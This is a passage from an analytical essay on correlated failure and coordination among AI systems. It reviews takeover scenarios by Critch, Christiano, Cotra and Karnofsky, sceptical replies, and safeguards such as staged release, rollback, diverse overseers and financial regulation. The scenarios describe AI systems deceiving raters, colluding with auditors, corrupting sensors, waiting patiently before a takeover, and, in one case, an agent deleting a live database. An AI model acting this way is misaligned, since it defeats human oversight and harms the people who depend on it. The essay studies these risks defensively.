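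For a while, people benefit enormously from cheap goods. That makes it hard to take the companies to court, because competition law is concerned with harm to consumers. By the time everyone agrees that the companies are pursuing the wrong objectives, their facilities are well defended and people depend on the companies for basic needs. The companies keep producing until they have used up or destroyed things that people need but machines don't, such as drinking water and the oxygen in the air.

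Critch retells the story with engineering automated before management, and again with banks that automate instead of being left behind, and the ending stays the same. He calls this kind of sequence a *robust agent-agnostic process* because it keeps going if one participant drops out, and it doesn't matter much who performs each step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep walking and the straggler catches up, no matter who is leading.

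The main force in the story is competition, which resembles contagion because each company that automates pushes its rivals to do the same. The companies also coordinate in the ordinary sense, by sending messages and signing contracts, but the contracts are about steel and electricity, and none is a plan to defeat people. An investigator could therefore find millions of messages proving that the companies coordinate without finding any evidence of a plot.

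A faster version does include a bargain over territory. It begins with software organisations that make contracts and hold money without human managers. There are five after one month and dozens after two. In the second year, three of them begin covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. They agree to divide the planet into three sectors, then fortify their borders in case the agreement fails. By then people can no longer stop any of them, so the deal prevents a war among the three but isn't what defeats humanity.

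Similarity matters less here than in Hubinger's argument, because companies running different software could face the same pressure. Their goals do have to be flawed, though. One commenter pointed out that a company aligned with its shareholders could also automate fully, trade with the others and produce just as efficiently, and asked where it would start using its resources against its shareholders' interests. In Critch's story, the answer is that the companies' real objectives are opaque results of training for productive business practices. If only a few companies had such objectives, the others could keep supplying people and might resist the destruction of the water and air. The story therefore relies on similar training as a common cause of the misalignment and on competition to spread it.

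Critch also describes a "flash war" between two countries that have each promised to annihilate the other if attacked. One country's warning system malfunctions and reports an attack. The system then either retaliates automatically or misinforms the people who have orders to retaliate, and everybody dies in both versions. A single fault is enough to cause the catastrophe because the policy of deterrence spreads its effects, and the systems don't need to cooperate.

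*Gradual Disempowerment* relies even less on a plan. In its account, people could end up with little influence even if no AI system ever tried to take it from them. Kulveit and his co-authors argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they depended on people. A government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a company needs workers and customers. As AI replaces human labour, these institutions have less reason to respond to human needs. Each replacement may make sense to whoever pays for it, and anyone who refuses may fall behind competitors.

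This argument does not require AI systems to coordinate, so objections to AI coordination do not weaken it. But it is still a poor example of correlated failure, because none of the systems has to fail at its assigned task, and the change may take decades.

### Christiano's sensors

In Christiano's 2021 story, AI systems run factories, investments and armies that people no longer understand, so people judge the systems by their results. Early mistakes are easy to see. In one, a factory's AI colludes with the AI auditors that value its output to produce an excellent quarterly report with no revenue behind it. In another, investors lose money in a Ponzi scheme that their AI advisers recommended. People respond by adding cameras, auditing the auditors and penalising any system whose good results later prove false.

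This works for years. The systems learn to avoid anything that people will eventually recognise as trouble. But the goal they have learned is for things to look good, and AI systems also make the sensors that determine how things look. In the end, machines corrupt the sensors, seize data centres and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene, while every report remains positive.

A common cause explains almost everything until the final step. Training has taught each system to produce good reports, and each does so in its own area. The final step is different because people have built the sensors to monitor one another, so if someone tampers with the link to one camera, a hundred others can record it. A system that corrupted a single camera would be caught and penalised, so it would gain nothing unless the others also failed.

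Christiano acknowledges something like this when he describes variations on the story. He writes that a system that cared only about the rewards going to its own copy "doesn't have to seize the sensors all at once", which implies that the systems in the main version do. One system might control enough of the world to do this alone. Otherwise, many systems would have to act together, or each would have to expect the others to act.

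A reader asked Christiano whether the systems had coordinated, since they seemed to be on the same side. He answered, "I don't think the AI systems are all on the same team." He said most of them compete in ordinary ways, as the marketing systems of two burger chains might. But he thought they would tend to bring about outcomes in which people were deceived and many systems achieved their goals. He had no strong view on whether this would involve explicit coordination.

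The most charitable reading relies on the systems' unusual goal. If every system wants all the reports to look good, corrupting the sensors helps them all, and no system has a reason to undo another's tampering. They could contribute to the takeover a little at a time, without an agreement, as long as each piece of tampering was too small or too strange for people to notice. This is much easier than cooperation among systems that want different things. Christiano says the assumption about goals makes the story feel more like a contest between humans and machines than it otherwise would.

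Another reader asked why a security system would not expose the plot to earn a large reward. In Christiano's story, people have AI watchdogs, but by the end people can't tell a real warning from a false one. A sceptical auditor always reports a problem and can never demonstrate it in terms that people understand. The plot can therefore succeed without an agreement among the systems to keep quiet. If people could still recognise a true warning, Christiano would have to explain much better why no system gave one.

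### Many copies called Alex

Cotra's fictional company, Magma, trains a model called Alex by having people rate its work on many kinds of tasks. She assumes that Magma tries to build the most powerful model it can, that this training method is enough to produce one, and that the company takes only obvious safety measures. Alex comes to understand how people train and judge it. Because people make mistakes, deceiving them sometimes earns a higher rating than honesty. Training therefore pushes Alex to look safe at all times while manipulating people when that raises its ratings.

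Magma then deploys many copies of Alex to do scientific research. They change the world so fast that people lose track of what the copies are doing. At that point, Cotra argues, the best way for Alex to secure its rewards, or almost anything else it might want, is to take control away from people permanently.

Everything up to deployment can happen to each copy separately, because all the copies come from the same training. The essay's opening summary then describes the takeover as if there were only one copy, saying that Alex "launches a takeover attempt when it expects to succeed". That wording would be harmless if a single copy could take over the world, but if success depends on thousands of copies in different laboratories, they have to agree on when to act and divide the work, and how they do this needs explaining.

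There is a good case that copies of the same model could coordinate. They have the same weights, so they would often judge a situation in the same way, and a company that uses them for joint research would give them ways to communicate. It is less clear that they would want the same thing, because each copy might care only about its own rewards. Such copies might still work together to remove human control, but they would then have to divide whatever they gained.

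Shared training could also explain why people get few warnings. If one copy tried to seize control too early and failed, Magma would probably give Alex a large negative reward, which Cotra thinks could teach it to be more patient and calculating. Because Magma trains all the copies as one model, every copy would learn the same lesson, and they could all stop making early attempts without agreeing to do so.

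Cotra thinks slower progress and more specialised models are more likely than this scenario, but that her conclusions would mostly still hold. That is plausible for the argument about deception, since any model trained on human ratings would have a similar incentive to exploit the raters' mistakes. The argument about takeover is harder to transfer. Specialised models would have different weights and might have different goals, so something other than sharing one model would have to explain why they cooperate.

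### The premise behind Karnofsky's numbers

Karnofsky explicitly asks readers to suppose that, "for some weird reason", people keep designing AI systems that "coordinate with each other to try and overthrow humanity". He wants to show that such systems could win without being smarter than people, and he leaves their motives to other essays.

His argument rests mostly on the number of copies that could be run. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trains the first human-level system could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces and perhaps 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to pay for more copies, recruit human allies, and set up protected sites where nobody could switch them off.

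The premise matters most when Karnofsky considers whether a balance of power would protect people. If many companies and governments had AI, perhaps no group of systems could overpower the rest. He replies that this doesn't help if the systems have goals different from ours and are willing to coordinate against us: "What matters is the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans." His reply follows from the premise, but people who raise the objection usually doubt the premise.

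Some arithmetic shows how much depends on it. Suppose AI systems control a share A of the resources that matter in a conflict, people control the rest, and the side with more resources wins. If a fraction c of the AI resources joins a revolt and the remainder helps people, the revolt wins when

A × c > (1 − A) + A × (1 − c), or c > 1 / (2A)

If the remainder stays neutral instead, the revolt wins when

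A × c > 1 − A, or c > (1 − A) / A

| AI share of resources | Share of AI that must revolt, if the rest help people | Share that must revolt, if the rest stay neutral |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 83% | 67% |
| 70% | 71% | 43% |
| 90% | 56% | 11% |

Divisions among AI systems protect people well at first, but less as AI gains resources, especially if the systems that don't revolt merely stand aside. Real conflicts don't always follow this pattern. A small group with a biological weapon could do immense harm, and a large group could lose because its members distrusted one another.

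Karnofsky offers an analogy that partly supports his premise. In a civil war or revolution, he notes, people mostly avoid hopeless attacks on the government, then start fighting quickly once they see a chance to win together. AI systems might likewise behave well and wait, as the sailors do in Kokotajlo's mutiny. But populations with grievances often fail to revolt, and revolutionaries often quarrel among themselves. One commenter divided the missing argument into three parts: AI systems would have to want to overthrow humanity, be willing to coordinate with one another, and be able to do it. None of these follows from the number of copies, though that number is a reason the answers matter.

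### Why AI systems might not unite

Eric Drexler, best known for his early work on nanotechnology, has argued since at least 2019 that people can make collusion among AI systems difficult. He expects much of AI's usefulness to come from many specialised services. People could have some systems propose a plan and others criticise it, using systems with different training, information and tasks. A plot among them would be fragile because every system that could expose it would have to stay quiet. Developers could make such silence less likely by rewarding systems for finding one another's faults and by preventing them from forming long relationships.

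This argument is about what people could arrange, and it doesn't guarantee that they will. It is strongest where the systems really differ. To simplify her story, Cotra assumes a single model instead of the collection of specialised models Drexler describes. His safeguards would have fewer differences between systems to rely on if she is right, while she would need another reason for the systems to cooperate if they are specialised.

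Similarity can also defeat Drexler's arrangement without any collusion, if the critic shares the planner's blind spots. The people relying on the critic would then hear no objection to a flawed plan, just as they would if the critic were colluding with the planner.

The researcher Matthew Barnett doubts that AI systems would see themselves as one side. Different companies will train them for different customers, so they will probably have competing interests. People of every nation and class have found allies in other nations and classes, and some AI systems might likewise ally with people against other AI systems. Barnett also stresses that war is expensive and risky. A system that can get what it wants through trade may prefer to keep the laws that protect property and contracts, because those laws also protect it from other AI systems.

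This is a serious objection to any story in which all the world's AI systems join a single revolt. It resembles Ngo's comparison with political leaders, who rarely all launch coups at once. But it depends on the systems having divided interests and continuing to benefit from obeying the law. Copies of one model might have much less to fight over. A system that expected people to retrain or replace it might also expect little protection from the law, because current law doesn't let AI systems own property.

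*Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the sceptics a different answer. The post calls it "pretty anti-natural" to expect AI systems to cooperate with us but not with each other, particularly when developers are training them to work together on coding projects too large for any one agent. The skill is the same whether or not people approve of the result. This answers anyone who thinks AI systems will be unable to coordinate, but it has less force against Barnett, who doubts that they would have a motive to. Agents that work well as a team on one company's software may have no reason to join a rival company's agents in a revolt.

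The sceptics' arguments therefore affect the stories unequally:

- They do most damage to Karnofsky's premise when it covers every AI system in the world, and to the deal between rivals in *AI 2027*. In both, separate systems have to choose each other over people.
- Against Cotra's copies, Agent-4 and Sable, the argument from divided interests is weaker, because each story concerns copies of one model. It would become stronger if the copies cared about their own separate rewards. A system that could win alone would escape the objection entirely.
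- Christiano's 2021 story loses some plausibility if AI watchdogs have reasons to expose one another, but only if people can still understand and believe the warnings.
- The Production Web needs companies to trade, which divided interests do nothing to prevent. *Gradual Disempowerment* needs no cooperation between AI systems at all.

Barnett's picture of peaceful trade has something in common with the last two stories. AI systems could lawfully acquire most of the world's wealth through transactions that each seemed worthwhile. Even without a revolt, whether that would be good for people depends on the systems' goals and on how much influence people kept.

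Division among AI systems isn't automatically safe either. In Martin's two additional scenarios, the systems can't cooperate, which leads to wars that kill people. A sceptic who shows that AI systems would fight one another has therefore ruled out a coordinated takeover but strengthened the case for these wars.

### A classification with no place for the bad update

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Lewis Hammond and many co-authors for the Cooperative AI Foundation, sorts failures among groups of AI agents into three classes. In *miscoordination*, agents have the same objective but fail to act on it together. In *conflict*, agents with different objectives fail to cooperate. In *collusion*, agents cooperate in a way that people don't want. The takeover stories that rely on coordination mostly belong under collusion, and Martin's automated wars belong under conflict.

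Hammond and his co-authors treat correlated failure under *network effects*, one of seven risk factors that can contribute to any of the three classes, rather than as a fourth class. They discuss homogeneity there, alongside the spread of errors from one agent to another. That heading suits contagion, which needs links between agents, but is awkward for common-cause failure, which can occur without them.

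The classes sort failures by how the agents' objectives and actions fit together, so none of them describes what happens when a bad update makes a thousand copies of the hospital agent misread the package codes. The copies aren't fighting, conspiring or failing to work together.

The same similarity could still cause miscoordination. During a shortage, for example, the copies might need to spread their orders across suppliers but all choose the same one because they share a way of choosing. "Miscoordination" would correctly describe the result, but an investigator would also need to know about the shared way of choosing.

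## Which safeguards work against correlated failure and which against coordination

Installing the bad update at twenty hospitals first would have contained the damage. The same precaution would do little about a thousand agents that wait until they are all running and then agree to boycott a supplier. Anyone paying for a safeguard therefore needs to know whether it reduces the risk of correlated failure or of coordination.

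| Safeguard | Against a shared fault | Against contagion | Against coordination | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | Helps if the models don't share the fault | Helps if a misleading input fools only some of them | Makes it harder for systems to predict one another, but doesn't stop messages | Upkeep, and more chances that one system is bad |
| Staged release | Limits how many systems a bad update reaches | Limits how many failures can start a chain | Does little if the systems wait until they are numerous | Urgent fixes arrive later |
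| Tested rollback | Works if the old version lacks the fault | Works if it is faster than the spread | Works only if the systems can't block it | Keeping an old version ready to run |
| Fallback without AI | Keeps the service running | Keeps the service running if it has no link to the failing systems | Reduces what systems can gain by acting together | Staff, practice and spare capacity |
| Overseers built differently | Catch faults they don't share | Can interrupt a chain early | Less likely to join in | Finding and testing suitable overseers |
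| Limits on contact | Do nothing | Slow it | Hinder open agreement but not tacit coordination | Loss of useful cooperation and warnings |

### Staged release and rollback

If a bad update reaches only 20 hospitals, the technicians can repair every agent in a day. But when an update corrects a dangerous fault, the other 980 hospitals keep that fault until the trial ends.

A trial also finds only the faults that show themselves while it lasts. Suppose the circumstances that trigger a fault arise at one hospital in a hundred each week. A week's trial at 20 hospitals then has a chance of only

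1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

of revealing it, compared with 87% for a trial at 200 hospitals. Neither trial would expose agents that had learned to pursue low spending if the price rise that triggers their misconduct is still two years away.

Reid and colleagues recommend moving from simulations to isolated tests, and then to a limited pilot before full deployment. They warn that people may supervise a pilot more closely than the finished system, which can hide problems. Pilots are even less effective against coordination. Twenty agents in a pilot could not resist the people who run a thousand hospitals, so agents that would defect only in large numbers have good reason to behave well during the pilot.

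Rollback helps with faults that a trial misses. Ghanem treats reversibility as the most important factor in deciding how freely an AI system may act. He describes a 2025 case in which a coding agent deleted a live database during a declared freeze on changes. A snapshot made recovery possible. The vendor then separated test data from live data, improved its rollback and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

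In principle, rollback works on both faulty and misaligned systems. But agents that have changed their own access settings could block it, so the means of stopping them must be outside their control. Ghanem similarly argues that if an attacker has compromised the model that every internal check runs on, only a control outside that model still works.

### Fallbacks and overseers that don't share the fault

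A fallback that doesn't use AI covers the widest range of causes, because the hospital can use it before anyone knows why the agents stopped. It might be a clerk with a telephone, or a simple program that reorders a drug when the hand-counted stock falls below a set level. Agents also have less to gain from stopping together if people can manage without them.

However, the fallback has to be large enough to handle many failures at once. Waymo's remote workers could help a few cars at a time but not hundreds, and a national team of emergency buyers might cope with ten hospitals but not a thousand. The people who take over also need to be in practice. Ghanem draws on research into automation to argue that the more reliable a machine is, the less practice its operators have had when they must take over. He recommends scheduling regular practice without AI.

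Overseers need to differ from the systems they watch, since AI judges favour models like themselves and several alignment techniques could fail under the same conditions. Ghanem prefers conventional tools as overseers, such as programs that enforce fixed rules and mathematical proofs that software meets its specification. A rule flagging any hospital that stopped ordering a drug in daily use would catch both the misread package codes and the boycott. But such tools detect only the problems their designers specified, and a program that meets a wrong specification perfectly can still do harm.

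People can be useful overseers because their training differs so much from a model's, but they can lose this advantage. Ghanem expects reviewers to share more of a model's mistakes if they see its verdict before recording their own judgement, though the evidence he cites is indirect.

Organisational separation is a poor guide to how independent an overseer is. The software standard IEEE 1012 requires an independent checker to be technically, managerially and financially separate from the developer. A developer and a checker at different companies could meet all three conditions while licensing the same model.

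Ghanem would instead use his ratio of the checker's two miss rates, on the builder's flaws and on flaws from elsewhere. Suppose an AI system puts a flaw in 10% of its programs, and the checker misses 20% of flaws planted by other people but 60% of the system's own. Then

flawed programs that pass, if the two are independent = 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%

flawed programs that actually pass = 0.1 × 0.6 = 6%

The ratio is 3, so three times as many flaws escape as the checker's general record would suggest. Ghanem recommends measuring the ratio separately for each type of flaw, because a checker may be independent on memory errors but not on errors about who has permission to do what. Updating either model can change the ratio, so an old measurement may not apply to the current pair. The proposal has not yet been tried. Ghanem reports no new experiment and acknowledges that nobody has directly measured whether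 AI systems that build, defend and test software all fail together.

### What limits on contact can't do

Blocking messages between agents does not protect against a shared fault, because a bad update disables isolated and connected copies alike. Blocking messages can reduce conformity, which comes from what the agents tell one another.

Limits can also slow contagion. In the earlier example of a spreading hospital failure, the technicians lost control once about 667 systems were down. If having fewer links between services halved the number of further breakdowns, that threshold would double to about 1,333, so the technicians could recover even if all thousand agents failed at once.

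Isolating agents from one another makes open agreement harder, but they may find a channel that nobody intended, as they did before the Hugging Face attack. Tacit coordination needs no channel. Isolation also blocks useful communication. An agent that notices the wrong package codes can't warn the others, and hospitals can't use their agents to share scarce drugs.

### Ten copies or ten designs

Using different models involves a trade-off that the other safeguards avoid. Suppose a country relies on ten AI systems, each with a 5% chance of being misaligned. If ten teams built them independently,

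P(at least one is misaligned) = 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

P(all ten are misaligned) = 0.05¹⁰ ≈ 1 in 10 trillion

If the ten systems are copies of one system, the chance that at least one is misaligned and the chance that all are misaligned are both 5%. Variety leaves the average number of misaligned systems at 0.5, but it replaces a small chance that all ten are misaligned with a larger chance that one or two are.

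| Misaligned systems needed for a disaster | Chance with ten independent designs | Chance with ten copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 5% |
| 2 | 8.6% | 5% |
| 3 | 1.2% | 5% |
| 6 (a majority) | about 1 in 360,000 | 5% |
| 10 | about 1 in 10 trillion | 5% |

Ten copies of one design are the better choice if a single misaligned system could do irreparable harm, for instance by helping to release a deadly pathogen. The copies are eight times less likely to include a misaligned system, and people can focus on checking one design. If people could contain one or two misaligned systems and the greater danger is a united majority, ten different designs are better. The aligned systems could then help find and replace the misaligned ones, whereas if the ten copies were misaligned, there would be no aligned system to help.

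The table shows how many systems are misaligned, but misaligned systems don't always act together. The 5% figure for a united majority of copies is too high if the copies would compete with one another, though a shared trigger could still make them all misbehave at once.

The choice also depends on the quality of each design. Ten teams with a tenth of the safety budget each might do worse work than one well-funded team. If their systems each had a 10% chance of being misaligned, the chance of at least three misaligned systems would be 7%, which is higher than the 5% for copies. The chance that a majority would be misaligned would still be about 1 in 6,800.

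Independence matters even more than quality for the rarest outcomes. Suppose there is a 1% chance that something all ten teams share, such as a training method, makes every system misaligned, and each system's total risk remains 5%. The chance that at least one is misaligned falls only slightly, to 34%, but the chance that all ten are misaligned rises from 1 in 10 trillion to about 1 in 100. A misaligned majority would be about 5 times less likely with ten varied systems than with ten copies of one system, instead of 18,000 times less likely.

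A single hospital has little reason to care whether other hospitals use the same model. Its own agent has a 5% chance of being misaligned either way, so the hospital will probably buy the best model it can afford. Variety in models mainly benefits the country as a whole, so a health ministry has more reason than any hospital to pay for it.

### Variety is hard to buy

Experiments on software suggest that using different models provides some protection, but much less than it would if the models failed independently. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tests programs written by twelve models on 224 problems. Taking a majority vote of five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. The choice of models mattered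 much more than the programming language or the prompt's wording, so a buyer who wants variety should start with the models.

Voting can still be useful for tasks where occasional errors are tolerable. In the missile-interceptor experiment by Ron and colleagues, 68% of the possible teams of three programs made no mistakes in a million tests, compared with 56% of single programs.

The simulated-market study *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* is more pessimistic. It tested seven models on 64 trading scenarios that varied recent price movements, analysts' opinions, and the gap between an asset's price and its true value. The study first removed the part of each model's trading that the gap explained, because trading to close the gap makes prices more accurate. It then compared the remainders for all 21 pairs of models. If these were unrelated, they would cancel out when many models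 traded together.

The remainders did not cancel out. Their variance was 0.021 for a single model, and the researchers calculated that combining any number of models could not reduce it below 0.010. Pairs of models with higher scores on general tests of ability had more similar remainders, while sharing a provider made no statistically significant difference. The researchers conclude that adding more providers "does not address the dominant driver" of correlated failure, which they take to be capability.

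This conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The study lists two models from each of four companies, so no more than four of the 21 pairs could have had the same provider. With so few, the study could easily have missed an effect of provider. The much larger comparison by Kim and colleagues linked shared mistakes to both company and capability, so both probably matter. A buyer who chooses the best model from each of several companies may gain some variety by using different companies but lose some by choosing only the most capable models.

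### When every trader reads the same false report

The same researchers also simulated a market to see how correlated trading would affect prices. The asset's true value started at 100, rose to 120 a third of the way through, and later fell to 90. Some traders bought and sold at random, and in each successive simulation the researchers replaced more of them with copies of a language model. They measured the *tracking error*, the average distance between the price and the true value.

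When the information was accurate, the price followed the true value more closely as the models' share of the market grew, because the models were similar and all pushed the price in the right direction.

In a later test, every model saw eight market comments per round. When the comments were vague and mixed, the models still did better than random traders. In another version, all eight comments claimed that the models' estimate of the asset's value was 25–30% too high and told them to trade on a lower figure. In markets with no random traders, the tracking error was then five to seven times what random traders alone produced. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments were mixed.

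The shared false information caused the failure, and the traders exchanged no messages, so limiting contact between them would not have helped. Each market contained copies of only one model, so the results don't show whether a mixture of models would have done better. The researchers' mathematics suggests that mixing different kinds of model would reduce errors that come from their design and training, but not errors that come from information they all receive. Giving traders separate sources of information might therefore help more than giving them different models.

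### Training models to make different mistakes

Developers might be able to reduce shared errors during training. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold ask whether a developer with one dataset can train several accurate models that are rarely all wrong about the same person. If several hospitals used such models to decide who needs urgent treatment, a patient wrongly turned away from one hospital could try another, unless every model made the same mistake.

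Some mistakes come from gaps in the data. If one patient in 1,000 has an unusual form of a disease, the chance that a set of 1,000 records contains no such patient is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

Every model trained on those records could then miss the disease, and training more models on them would not supply the missing information. With 5,000 records, the chance that this information is missing falls to 0.7%. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, only more data can reduce this kind of joint failure.

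Other mistakes come from random choices during training, such as the order in which a model sees the records. Training again with new random choices can help. Cohen and colleagues use a property called *pointwise replicability*, which means that if the random choices stay the same, models trained on different records will usually give the same answer about a given patient. When training has this property, a mistake probably came from an unlucky random choice rather than from the particular records used, so a model trained with new choices may get the answer right.

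Let q be the chance that one model is wrong about a given patient, and suppose it is below one half. Let ρ be the largest chance that the answer changes when the records change but the random choices don't. Then, for at least a share 1 − √ρ of possible data sets,

P(all k models are wrong) ≤ (2q + √ρ)ᵏ

If q is 0.05 and ρ is 0.01, the expression in brackets is 0.2. For at least 90% of data sets, the probability that three models are all wrong is then at most 0.2³, or 0.8%. Three copies of one model would all be wrong 5% of the time.

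The method needs a lot of data, since reducing ρ from 0.1 to 0.01 takes roughly a hundred times as many records. Giving each model its own records is usually more efficient. If three separate sets are each large enough to keep a model's error at 5%, all three models are wrong only 0.05³ of the time, or 1 in 8,000. Cohen and colleagues argue that even when the total amount of data is fixed, two weaker models trained on separate halves often fail together less than two copies of a model trained on all of it.

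These results are theorems about yes-or-no decisions. Cohen and colleagues do not analyze models built on the same base model, which they leave for future work. Developers build many current products this way. Splitting the hospital records between two such products would not remove a mistake that both inherited from the base model.

### What financial regulators ask for

Finance offers the clearest example of officials trying to track dependence on a few models. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities internationally, surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. The FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) reports that many respondents ask firms whether they use AI from outside suppliers, but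 few ask how essential it is, and few collect data on whether AI makes firms trade alike. The FSB suggests indicators of how concentrated the suppliers are and how easily firms could replace them, but its recommendations are not binding.

The FSB has since put more emphasis on recovery and control. In August 2026, it published a call from its chair, Andrew Bailey, for safe model releases, strong response and recovery plans, and resilience among critical technology suppliers (FSB, 2026). His most immediate concern was cyberattacks, but recovery plans would also help after a shared fault.

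In June 2026 the FSB had also proposed twelve practices for financial firms, again non-binding. Mondaq's *The FSB's Sound Practices For Responsible AI Adoption* advises firms to keep a central inventory of their AI systems and manage the risks from outside suppliers more closely. TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026) reports that the draft called for limits on what agents can do and for human approval of high-risk actions, such as large transactions. Approval can stop a harmful action whether it results from a fault or from coordination between agents. But if thousands of agents request it at once, the approvers could face the same kind of queue as Waymo's remote workers. Ghanem suggests letting systems act quickly within limits people have set in advance, provided the actions are easy to reverse.

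The final version appeared in October. According to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), the FSB dropped an earlier suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees" and warned that agents don't reason like people. The practices mostly concern how each firm manages its own AI. A bank's inventory can show which models the bank depends on, but only an authority that combines many banks' inventories can see how many banks would fail together.
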